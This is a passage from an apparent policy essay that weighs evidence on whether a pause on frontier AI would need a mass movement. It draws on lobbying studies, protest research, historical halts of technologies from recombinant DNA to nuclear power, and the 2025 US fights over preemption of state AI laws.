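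Support from mid-level officials, such as congressional committee chairs, was the only resource linked fairly consistently to success, though only weakly. This is some evidence that insider work helps. Business groups were more than twice as likely as citizen groups to have allies in the White House or the party leadership, but those allies did not reliably bring victory.

Money may matter more than these figures suggest. Groups spend most when they expect a hard fight, so a large budget is partly a sign of strong opposition. Rich and poor organisations also often work on the same side, as when drug companies and AIDS activists jointly lobbied for funds to buy medicine. Existing policy also reflects what the rich won in earlier decades.

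The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) examined whether these results are consistent with those of Gilens and Page, who found that interest groups had a large influence. They probably are. Gilens and Page measured how far the most powerful groups leaned to one side, and a proposal with five of them strongly against it and none in favour had only a 16 per cent chance of adoption. In many of the 98 issues, both sides had strong backing. Resources may therefore matter most when only one side has any, though neither study tested this directly. If so, a pause movement could achieve a good deal by giving legislators some organised support against the industry.

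Whether a side wanted to keep the existing policy predicted the outcome much better than money did. After two years, nothing had changed on almost seven in ten issues, and after four years there was still no change on six in ten. Opponents of a pause benefit from this because they only have to prevent a law.

Where policy had changed after four years, major changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. This fits the idea that a movement should prepare for a rare opportunity, but preparation can take a long time. Lobbying went on for at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues, and supporters of a pause who expect superintelligence sooner may not have that long.

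### Rain and the Tea Party

The strongest evidence that protest changes politics comes from the Tea Party, a conservative movement against government spending and taxes. On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies across the country. Conservative areas presumably had larger rallies and would have voted Republican anyway, so Madestam and colleagues used differences in rally size caused by the weather, which had nothing to do with local politics.

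Researchers can use rainfall to estimate how rallies affect later votes. They compare counties with similar populations, voting histories and chances of rain in April, where some had rain on the day of the rallies and others stayed dry. More people turn up in the dry counties. Politics cannot have caused the weather, so if dry counties then vote differently from wet ones, on average over a large number of counties, the weather must have set off the difference. If rain can affect later votes only by disrupting the rallies, the difference in votes shows the rallies' effect. Statisticians call rainfall used in this way an instrumental variable.

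The analysis covered 2,758 counties and adjusted for each county's usual chance of rain, past election results and population. Rain cut attendance roughly in half. By 2010, counties that stayed dry on the day of the rallies had about 13 per cent more local organisers than counties where it rained, and their residents gave about 14 per cent more to a Tea Party campaign fund. The dry counties also held much larger rallies on the same date a year later.

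The rallies also affected elections. For every additional 0.1 per cent of a county's population who protested, the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections was 1.9 percentage points higher, so a dry day instead of a wet one raised that share by about 1.6 points. Members of Congress whose districts had large protests voted more conservatively, and Democrats in districts with dry rallies were more likely to retire. To check whether these results were due to chance, Madestam and colleagues repeated the calculation with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008. No other date gave a total effect as large.

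The method's weak point is the assumption that rain mattered only through attendance. *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, by the political scientist Jonathan Mellon, lists 194 variables that researchers have linked to the weather, and rain might affect the outcome of a study like this one through any of them. Most seem unlikely to connect one wet day to an election 18 months later. But rain may also have cancelled speeches, kept photographers away and lowered the mood of those who came. A good rally could then have a real effect even though the estimate per protester was too high. In a county of 100,000 people and 30,000 votes, that estimate implies that 100 extra protesters moved the result by 570 votes, which is a large effect for one afternoon's rally.

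Madestam and colleagues think the rallies had such a large effect because people met there, formed local groups and went on to recruit their neighbours. They doubt that the rallies worked by showing politicians what voters wanted, because the effect on how members of Congress voted should then have faded as other information became available, and it did not. If they are right, a protest's size on the day matters less than whether its participants keep working together afterwards.

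A pause movement should not expect to match these results soon. The Tea Party held rallies in 542 counties on one day, with average attendance of 815, while PauseAI's London protest drew 300 people. The Tea Party also had rich backers and friendly television coverage, and its supporters knew which party to vote for, whereas supporters of a pause do not yet have an obvious party. The Tea Party helped Republicans win the House of Representatives, but even with these advantages it did not get President Obama's health care law repealed, which was one of its main aims.

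### Other protests

Omar Wasow, a political scientist, found effects of a similar size in a 2020 study of Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Nonviolent protests also led to more newspaper coverage of civil rights and more speeches about it in Congress, especially when police or white mobs attacked the protesters.

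Violent protests, by contrast, led newspapers and politicians to focus on law and order, and white voters moved towards the Republicans. To estimate the size of this shift, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. He found that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white votes and probably decided that year's presidential election.

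The result for nonviolent protest is less certain than the one for the Tea Party, because activists chose where to march and Wasow had to adjust statistically for differences between places. The range of estimates for the riots is also very wide, and the outcome is again votes for a party. Still, his study is good evidence that a movement's effect depends on its behaviour as well as its size, and that the effect can be harmful.

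The Tea Party and the civil rights movement are both famous, so studying them raises the selection problem again. The economists Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons tried to avoid it in a 2024 working paper on 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022, including campaigns about guns, immigration and the environment. They tracked online activity and opinion surveys before and after each wave of protest. The protests produced a lot of online activity, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after the killing of George Floyd in 2020 clearly changed political attitudes or voting. The typical protest movement may therefore achieve much less than the Tea Party did. However, Gethin and Pons mostly measured short-term effects, so they would have missed local groups that took years to grow.

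### The 3.5 per cent figure

Campaigners often cite a rule that no movement has failed once 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part. The rule comes from research by political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign whose largest event drew at least 3.5 per cent of the population had won.

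In the United States, 3.5 per cent would be about 12 million people. But all these campaigns wanted to overthrow a government, expel an occupying army or win independence, not to pass a law. A dictator can fall when so many people refuse to cooperate that soldiers and officials stop obeying orders. Legislators who reject a pause do not depend on the cooperation of its supporters in the same way, and they can stay in office if enough other voters approve of them. A correspondent quoted in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017) says that protests clearly succeeded against dictatorships, as in Eastern Europe in 1989, but that such clear cases are hard to find in democracies.

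The 3.5 per cent figure is unreliable even for revolutions. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that it was a tendency rather than a law, and cited Bahrain, where a movement failed after more than 6 per cent of the population had taken part. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5 per cent, so it is not a minimum either. A pause movement has no reason to adopt it as a target or to be discouraged by being far below it.

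### Attention and enacted law

Before a movement changes the law, it may get newspapers to cover its subject, a committee to hold a hearing, or a legislator to introduce a bill. Reviews of the research generally find that movements have more influence on these early steps than on the final vote.

In 2002 the sociologists Paul Burstein and April Linton summarised a decade of journal articles on how parties, interest groups and social movement organisations affect policy. The organisations had a detectable effect no more than about half the time. Burstein and Linton argued that they affect policy when they give elected officials information or resources relevant to re-election, which is close to PauseAI's theory. Burstein has also warned that researchers who leave out public opinion will credit organisations with changes that voters wanted anyway.

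Edwin Amenta and colleagues reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that the largest American movements had clearly influenced policy. They also concluded that researchers had rarely measured how much, and knew too little about what happens after an issue reaches the agenda. Marco Giugni compared environmental, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland, and found that protest seldom changed policy by itself. It had more effect when the movement had both favourable public opinion and allies in government.

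In 2006, Sarah Soule and Brayden King published a study of how state legislatures considered ratifying the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. They found that movement organisations had more influence on whether legislators introduced the measure than on the later votes. They argued that legislators become more cautious because each stage has stricter rules and larger consequences than the one before. A single sympathetic member can easily introduce a bill, but passing it takes a majority, and opponents have strong reason to mobilise before the final vote.

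Legislatures hold many hearings and pass few major laws, so effects on hearings are easier to detect. This may partly explain why studies find them more often than effects on laws. But the record on AI so far fits the pattern. ControlAI's campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords, and Sanders and Casar have introduced a bill that includes a pause, but no legislature has passed such a bill. These early successes are useful, but they are weak evidence that a binding law will follow.

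### How large an effect to expect

Successful protest movements shift about one or two percentage points of the vote, according to the better estimates. A loss of 1.6 points would have nearly unseated the legislator who won by 156,000 votes to 144,000, cutting her margin from 12,000 votes to 2,400. Few seats in Congress are that close, and most protest movements probably have smaller effects.

The effect on laws is harder to estimate. In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes that a narrow majority of the public favoured happened within four years about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent for changes that 80 per cent favoured. Much broader support therefore went with only 13 more adoptions per 100 proposals, and most of those proposals were far less costly to a powerful industry than a pause would be. By itself, a strong movement would probably raise the chance of a pause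 law by a few percentage points over a similar period. It could do more if an accident had already alarmed the public or if some AI companies had stopped resisting.

An effect of a few points could justify a large effort if the danger is as great as supporters believe. But these studies don't show that a pause needs a mass movement. They estimate how much public support and protest help on average, and none tests whether a law like an AI pause could pass without them.

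## Earlier attempts to stop or slow a technology

Experts and officials have restrained some technologies without a mass movement, and some very large movements have failed to restrain others. One binding halt that insiders won alone would disprove the general claim that such halts need a mass constituency. But it would be much weaker evidence about AI if the technology was worth little to its owners and to governments. So for each restraint, it matters who asked for it, who lost by it, and how much they lost.

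### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and a small group of colleagues wrote an open letter asking for a moratorium until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested when *Science* published the letter that July, but all of them observed the moratorium.

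The moratorium covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. In February 1975, seven months after the halt began, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions.

No law enforced the voluntary limits that researchers had placed on genetic engineering. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, made following safety rules a condition of its grants. Martin Cline, a Californian doctor, lost some of his funding after he broke the rules in 1980 by trying gene therapy on two patients abroad. The rules did not bind private companies. Congress considered laws that would have covered them, but scientists lobbied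 against the laws and none passed. The researchers' self-restraint may have helped them avoid legislation, because they could say they were already being careful.

The scientists also gave up little by pausing. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, their leaders knew one another, and the coming conference meant that the wait would be short. Commercial interest came soon after the pause began. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, one of the first companies to exploit it, started in 1976. Berg and his co-signers were also pausing their own experiments, whereas most people who signed the AI letter of 2023 were asking others to stop. Elon Musk signed that letter and founded an AI company the same year.

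The public became involved later, at the local level. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, stopped the riskier experiments in the city for about seven months. This moratorium was binding, unlike Berg's, but it ended in much the same way, with permission to go ahead under safety rules.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty against cloning human beings, which took effect in 2001 and binds the countries that have ratified it. Britain made cloning to produce a baby a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it. No case of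 a cloned baby has been confirmed.

No mass movement won the bans on human cloning. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans disapproved of cloning people, and politicians could easily guess how voters would react to it. But hardly anyone wanted to clone a person. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so human cloning would have been dangerous, and no industry expected to earn much from it.

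American politicians had a much harder time with cloning for medical research. Scientists and patients' groups hoped to clone embryos for this purpose without letting them develop into babies. In 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to ban cloning both for research and to produce babies. The bill stalled in the Senate, where supporters of the research opposed it and opponents of abortion would not accept a ban only on cloning babies. The United States therefore has no federal law against cloning a baby, although almost everyone in Congress opposed doing so. A coalition for an AI pause could split in the same way over whether to exempt medical research.

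### CFCs and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of insiders winning binding limits on a profitable product, in this case the CFC gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. The public therefore played a part, but as shoppers rather than as an organised movement. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the treaty that followed was mainly the work of scientists, officials and diplomats.

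Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and governments later tightened this to a full phase-out. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was expensive. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, whereas the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the treaty banning landmines.

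DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the science for years. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. It began supporting international limits in 1986. Many substitutes were not ready when governments signed the treaty, so it gave companies a reason to finish developing them. American officials also estimated that the skin cancers avoided would be worth far more than the limits would cost.

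PauseAI is right that frontier AI resembles CFCs in having few producers, but the comparison is weak in most other ways. Scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer, while the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a huge chemical company, but frontier AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies would be more likely to accept a treaty if they thought safer, narrower systems would earn them as much.

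### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners had criticised genetically modified (GM) crops since the 1980s, with little success. In 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and American GM soya began arriving in European ports. Over the next three years, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. Environmental groups, consumer groups and farmers campaigned against the crops, and some activists destroyed companies' test fields.

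The campaign against GM food had few large marches, and its support was easiest to see in what people chose to buy. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in 1998, and most of the big supermarkets followed within about a year. Their decisions gave politicians clear evidence of public opinion, because a supermarket loses money if it misjudges what its customers want.

A company could not sell a new GM crop in the European Union without approval, and national governments voted on each application. The EU approved nothing new after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The European Commission could legally have approved crops itself when governments failed to agree, but chose not to. After the new rules took effect, the Commission ended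 the halt in May 2004 by approving a type of sweetcorn for import.

This halt bound companies as firmly as a ban, although no law imposed it. It was possible only because officials had set up the approval system in 1990, when few voters had heard of GM crops. The mass campaign then gave governments a reason to use that system. An AI licensing law could work the same way, even if lawmakers never intended a pause. This is one of the better arguments for insider work, even for people who think a pause will eventually need mass support.

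Other explanations for the halt don't depend much on the campaign. Mad cow disease had just destroyed many people's trust in food regulators. Green parties had joined the governments of France, Germany and Italy. GM food was no tastier than ordinary food and hardly any cheaper, so shoppers gave up little by avoiding it. Most of the farmers who lost sales were in North and South America. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 2006, two years after the halt ended.

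Europe also kept importing GM soya for animal feed, because its livestock farmers had no cheap alternative. The campaign therefore defeated a powerful industry, but mainly over products Europeans could easily do without. The GM industry was also much smaller than today's AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth roughly 20 times as much as Monsanto, the leading GM company, was in the late 1990s, after adjusting for inflation.

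The effects lasted much longer than the halt. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million hectares in the United States.

### Nuclear power in four countries

In the 1970s, similar movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany got very different results. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt attributed the difference to the countries' political institutions. He called a system open if outsiders could easily influence policy, such as through competing parties or an independent legislature, and strong if the government could carry out its policies without much obstruction from courts, regional authorities or private companies.

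| | Open to outside influence | Closed to outside influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong at carrying out policy** | Sweden | France |
| **Weak at carrying out policy** | United States | West Germany |

Kitschelt expected movements in open systems to work mostly through elections, lobbying and the courts, and movements in closed systems to turn to confrontation. A movement in a strong, open system could change policy, while one in a weak system could at least obstruct a policy it had failed to change.

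France was the hardest place for the anti-nuclear movement to win. The government announced a huge nuclear building programme in 1974. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched against an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville in July 1977, and that the protest ended in violence. The government did not change its plans. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that in polls taken after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, more than three-quarters of French respondents thought that a similar accident could happen in France and that the public would not hear the truth about it. Even so, 45 per cent wanted the programme to continue, and 37 per cent opposed it.

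In Sweden, the dispute led to a referendum in March 1980. All three ballot options would have phased out nuclear power, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. But it also let the power companies finish the reactors they were building, so the number in operation rose from six to twelve. Only two had closed by 2010, when parliament dropped the phase-out. A pause law with a distant deadline could fail in the same way.

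Opponents in West Germany and the United States relied more on delay. Kitschelt noted that no appeal court in either country had permanently revoked a reactor's licence, but lawsuits and stricter safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Kolb cites an estimate that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without court delays and changes in safety requirements. In 2002, with the Green Party in government, Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power. It closed its last reactors in 2023.

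American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and interest rates were high, so many of these projects would probably have failed even without protests. Kolb argues that the anti-nuclear movement was partly responsible for the poor economics. Both explanations are probably right, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

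In 1976 California passed a law that was very close to a pause on new nuclear reactors. Campaigners had put a measure on the state ballot that would have severely restricted nuclear power. Days before the vote, the legislature passed a milder law that stopped new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Voters then rejected the ballot measure by about two to one, but the milder law blocked new reactors for decades. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because the state had defended it on economic grounds rather than on nuclear safety, which only the federal government could regulate. The campaign lost its vote but helped to win a binding halt with a stated safety condition, though only in one state and on an industry that was already in trouble.

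### Evidence from 18 countries

Kitschelt's four countries are too few to separate the effects of institutions, public opinion and the movements themselves. Kolb compared 18 industrial democracies in the period before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. For each country, he estimated what share of its existing and planned reactors had closed or never opened, leaving out those that closed for purely technical or economic reasons. He then checked which national features were associated with a larger share.

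The strength of the movement did not reliably predict the result. The very strong movements in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States achieved moderate results at best. The most successful movements, in Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway, were only moderately strong. Division among political leaders had the strongest link to success, followed by public opinion. Kitschelt's open institutions mattered only among the 14 countries that had already begun to build reactors.

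Movements also did much better where they were trying to keep nuclear power out, as in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway. Kolb attributes this to sunk costs, since a government that has already built reactors has more money and reputation to lose and will resist harder. This too is uncertain, because the four countries were small and had divided leaders and hostile publics, so acting before reactors were built may not have made the difference.

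These results count against the idea that larger movements win more, but they may understate movements' influence, because people protest less when leaders give in early. Researchers may also credit a division among leaders that the movement itself caused. Kolb recognised that only research that followed countries over time could test this. In Austria, division among leaders clearly helped the movement. Voters rejected the country's first reactor in a 1978 referendum by 50.47 to 49.53 per cent, after most leaders of the conservative opposition had argued against it.

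*The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparison of Western European countries, similarly found that neither a critical public nor large protests were enough to produce an anti-nuclear policy. A pause movement should therefore care a good deal about whether it can divide the leaders of the main parties without making the issue belong to one party.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze wanted something very like an international AI pause. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with ways to check that both had done so. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote the proposal in 1980. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people filled New York's Central Park and the surrounding streets, probably the largest political demonstration in American history until then. In polls, around 70 per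 cent of Americans supported a freeze, and that autumn voters in several states, including California, approved measures calling for one.

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained 26 seats in the November elections, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The freeze movement deserves some credit for that change. But amendments had weakened the resolution, which only urged the president to negotiate. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate, which Republicans controlled, rejected the freeze. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 of the 50 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it.

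The nuclear freeze movement had majority support, organisation and visibility on a scale that PauseAI has not reached. But it seems to have lacked enough people who would choose a president based on the issue. House members could also please the movement by voting for a non-binding freeze resolution while still voting for a missile. Supporters of an AI pause could have the same problem if they treat such resolutions as victories.

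*Protest Cycles and Political Process* explains the rise and decline of American peace movements by their political context, and that explanation fits the nuclear freeze campaign well. Reagan's military build-up and his officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war had frightened people, and the fear eased when he began to speak more about negotiation. In 1987 he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a binding treaty that eliminated their countries' medium-range land-based missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019. Some people credit the peace movement with pushing Reagan towards it, while others credit Gorbachev or the build-up. The freeze campaign had faded by 1987, so any effect it had on the treaty was indirect.

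### The climate bill of 2009

On 26 June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to limit American greenhouse gas emissions. The bill used cap and trade, in which the government sets a falling limit on emissions and companies buy and sell permits within it. Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats voted against it. It needed 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote.

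In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the failure of the US climate bill on an insider strategy with no popular base. She studied the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups that had negotiated a detailed plan for Congress. She thought the two sides had bargained on unequal terms. A company could win favourable terms inside USCAP while also belonging to business associations that fought the bill. The environmental groups needed an agreement and had no other plan, so they kept making concessions. Safety groups that negotiate with AI companies are in a similar position, unless they have support that does not depend on the companies' goodwill.

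USCAP's allies also tried to win public support. Al Gore's climate organisation had about $80 million to $100 million a year. A separate campaign reportedly had about 200 organisers in 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising. But Skocpol argued that these efforts treated citizens as an audience. The advertisements asked for general approval and said little about what the bill would do for anyone. In May 2009 only 24 per cent of Americans said they understood what cap and trade meant. Opponents told families that it would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

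She compared this with the campaign for Obama's health care law, which took place under the same president and Congress and during the same recession. Health reformers had built Health Care for America Now, a national coalition of unions, community organisations and consumer groups. Each member of its steering committee had to assign two employees to the campaign and contribute resources worth at least $500,000, though smaller groups could give less cash. In January 2010 the Democrats unexpectedly lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts and with it their sixtieth vote. The coalition kept pressing the party to pass the bill, and Obama signed it in March. Nobody put comparable pressure on senators over the climate bill.

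The bill's opponents did have a popular base. Tea Party supporters confronted Democrats at public meetings in the summer of 2009 and then helped defeat moderate Republicans in primaries. Senator John McCain, who had sponsored climate bills himself, faced a challenge from the right in 2010 and abandoned the cause. This is the most persuasive part of Skocpol's argument because it shows organised voters making a position too risky for politicians who had once held it. PauseAI wants to put the same kind of pressure on politicians, but in favour of regulation.

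Her claim is narrower than many summaries suggest. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) points out that she did not propose a general rule that laws need mass movements. She thought that reformers had to unite the Democrats because Republicans would no longer work with them, and that uniting the Democrats would take grassroots pressure. Her argument applies less directly to an AI pause if the pause still has possible supporters in both parties.

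### Replies to Skocpol

Some critics thought the recession was a better explanation. A reply in Time argued that environmental issues suffer when the economy is weak, and that a climate bill could not have won 60 votes in 2009. Skocpol had already pointed out that health reform passed in the same economy. But the recession could have helped health reform and hurt the climate bill, because people who feared losing their jobs had new reasons both to want secure health insurance and to fear higher energy costs.

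Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, defended the strategy in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He wrote that the campaigners had always planned to combine inside and outside work, but their alliances with unions, religious groups and veterans turned out weaker than they had hoped. He added that a grassroots movement takes years to build, and they had to act before the opportunity created by the 2008 election passed. He also partly blamed Obama's decision to prioritize health care and the oil companies, which began to fight the bill in earnest in the summer of 2009.

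Pooley was defending his own employer, but his point about time is good. He also said that many environmental groups with strong local networks did not join the campaign because the bill did not excite them. That supports Skocpol's argument more than his, since members are unlikely to work hard for a compromise that others wrote without them.

Joe Romm, a climate writer, blamed Obama and the Senate's rules in another Grist article. The Democrats could have tried to pass the bill as a budget measure, which needs only 51 votes, as they later did with part of the health reform. Romm thought their failure to try this was probably the biggest strategic mistake of all. In Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, Skocpol replied that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out that route for climate legislation. Senators from coal and manufacturing states did not want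 a climate bill to be able to pass without their votes, and she thought only pressure from their own voters would change that.

One weakness in Skocpol's comparison with health care received little attention in these exchanges. Democrats could pass health reform alone, so the coalition only had to keep them together. The climate bill needed some Republican votes from the start, because several Democrats from coal and oil states were sure to vote against it. A larger popular campaign might have won over a few of those Democrats, but it might also have met opposition from voters whose jobs depended on coal. David Roberts, in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, agreed with her that the radicalisation of the conservative movement was the root of the problem. There is therefore strong evidence that an insider bargain was not enough, but only fairly weak evidence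 that a mass base would have saved the bill.

Congress did pass a major climate law in 2022, by 51 votes to 50 in the Senate, using the budget route that Romm had wanted. The law mostly paid companies and households to use cleaner energy and did not cap emissions. Washington Monthly reports that ExxonMobil, manufacturers, unions and environmental groups welcomed the agreement behind it, although the main oil lobby and the US Chamber of Commerce organised opposition. In 2025 Republicans repealed much of the law. The law's passage suggests that the number of votes required, and who pays, can matter at least as much as the size of a movement. A pause would offer no subsidies, and it could not use the budget route because it is a ban.

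### How the cases compare

The table simplifies some of the judgments. "Binding result" includes refusals to grant approval, if companies could not legally go ahead without it.

| Case | Organised mass public? | Opposing interests | Binding result? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | Weak | No | 7 months |
| Human reproductive cloning | No, but wide disapproval | Very weak | Yes, in dozens of countries | Since the 1990s |
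| CFCs, 1987 | Mostly no | Moderate, then divided | Yes, a treaty | Since 1989 |
| GM crops in the EU | Yes | Strong, but partly foreign | Yes, approvals stopped | Over 5 years, then strict rules |
| Nuclear power, France | Yes | Very strong | No | – |
| Nuclear power, Sweden | Yes | Strong | Yes, a deadline for closure | 1980 to 2010, mostly unfulfilled |
| Nuclear power, West Germany | Yes | Strong | Not until 2002 | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
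| Nuclear power, United States | Yes | Strong, then weakened by costs | Only in some states | Decades in California |
| Nuclear freeze | Yes | Very strong | No | – |
| US climate bill, 2009 | No, mostly advertising | Very strong | No | – |

Insiders succeeded without a mass constituency when the technology was worth little or its main producer could switch to something else. None of their successes involved a technology that a rich industry and a major government both thought essential. This supports the case for a mass constituency, but only indirectly, because mass movements did not stop such a technology quickly either. Germany's nuclear phase-out law came about three decades after the first large protests.

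An AI pause would most resemble the nuclear freeze and the climate bill. Like the freeze, it would ask the American government to stop something that it considers necessary against a rival power, and to trust that the rival will stop too. Like the climate bill, it would threaten some of the country's richest companies and need 60 votes in the Senate. The freeze campaign had huge public support, while the climate campaign relied mainly on insiders and advertisements, and neither got a binding law. The French government also ignored a strong movement against nuclear power, which it saw as a national project.

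AI differs from these harder cases in ways that could make a pause easier to achieve. Only a few companies train frontier models, whereas a limit on carbon affects almost every business and household. People could also keep using existing models during a pause, so they would lose less at first than they do from higher energy prices. These advantages would shrink if the public came to expect large benefits from each new model, or if many more companies learned to train frontier models.

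Kolb's finding about sunk costs suggests that timing also matters. A halt to all frontier training would stop an existing industry, as in France. A ban on superintelligence alone would be closer to Denmark's choice, because nobody sells it yet and fewer people depend on it. The difference is shrinking because companies are building data centres in expectation of far more capable systems, and investors will want their money back. A movement that wants both would probably do better to press for the narrower ban first, while there is still less to lose.

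## Public opposition to AI in US law and elections, 2025 to 2026

Americans who dislike or fear AI have won several political fights since 2025, nearly all of them to stop something. They helped prevent Congress from overriding state AI laws, kept data centres out of dozens of towns, and voted against candidates backed by AI industry money. A pause would need a new federal law, so it matters how much the strength they showed in these fights would help them pass one.

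### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This kind of federal override of state law is called preemption. Congress had passed no broad AI law, so almost nothing would have replaced the states' rules.

The clause's supporters put it in a budget bill to avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money so that it would count as a budget measure.

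Most of the visible opposition came from people who held office or ran organisations. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress opposing the clause in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws that protect children online. Musicians wanted to keep a 2024 Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from the state, took up their case. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked the clause on his podcast, which has a loyal audience among the president's supporters.

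On 29 June Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz that shortened the clause's term from ten years to five and made exceptions for children's safety and artists' voices. She abandoned it the next day because she thought it still left children unprotected, and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the clause. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the clause.

The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats and every Democrat opposed the clause, so four Republicans were enough to remove it. Once Cruz lost those four, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by defending an unpopular clause that was going to lose, and Cruz himself voted to delete it. The vote is good evidence that a few Republicans would not accept preemption, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

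The September 2025 essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that popular opposition reached the Senate through Bannon and Blackburn, and that senators took it seriously because it did not seem manufactured. According to the essay, PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's.

That is probably right about PauseAI, which was tiny. It is harder to know what moved the senators, because they were also under pressure from governors and attorneys general, who would have lost power under preemption. Those state officials were a concentrated interest in Olson's sense. A pause would not take power from them, so its supporters cannot count on the same allies.

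### Preemption since the vote

Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time by adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after objections from both parties.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some broadband money. The order could not cancel any state law, because only Congress or a court can override one. New York still enacted the RAISE Act later that month.

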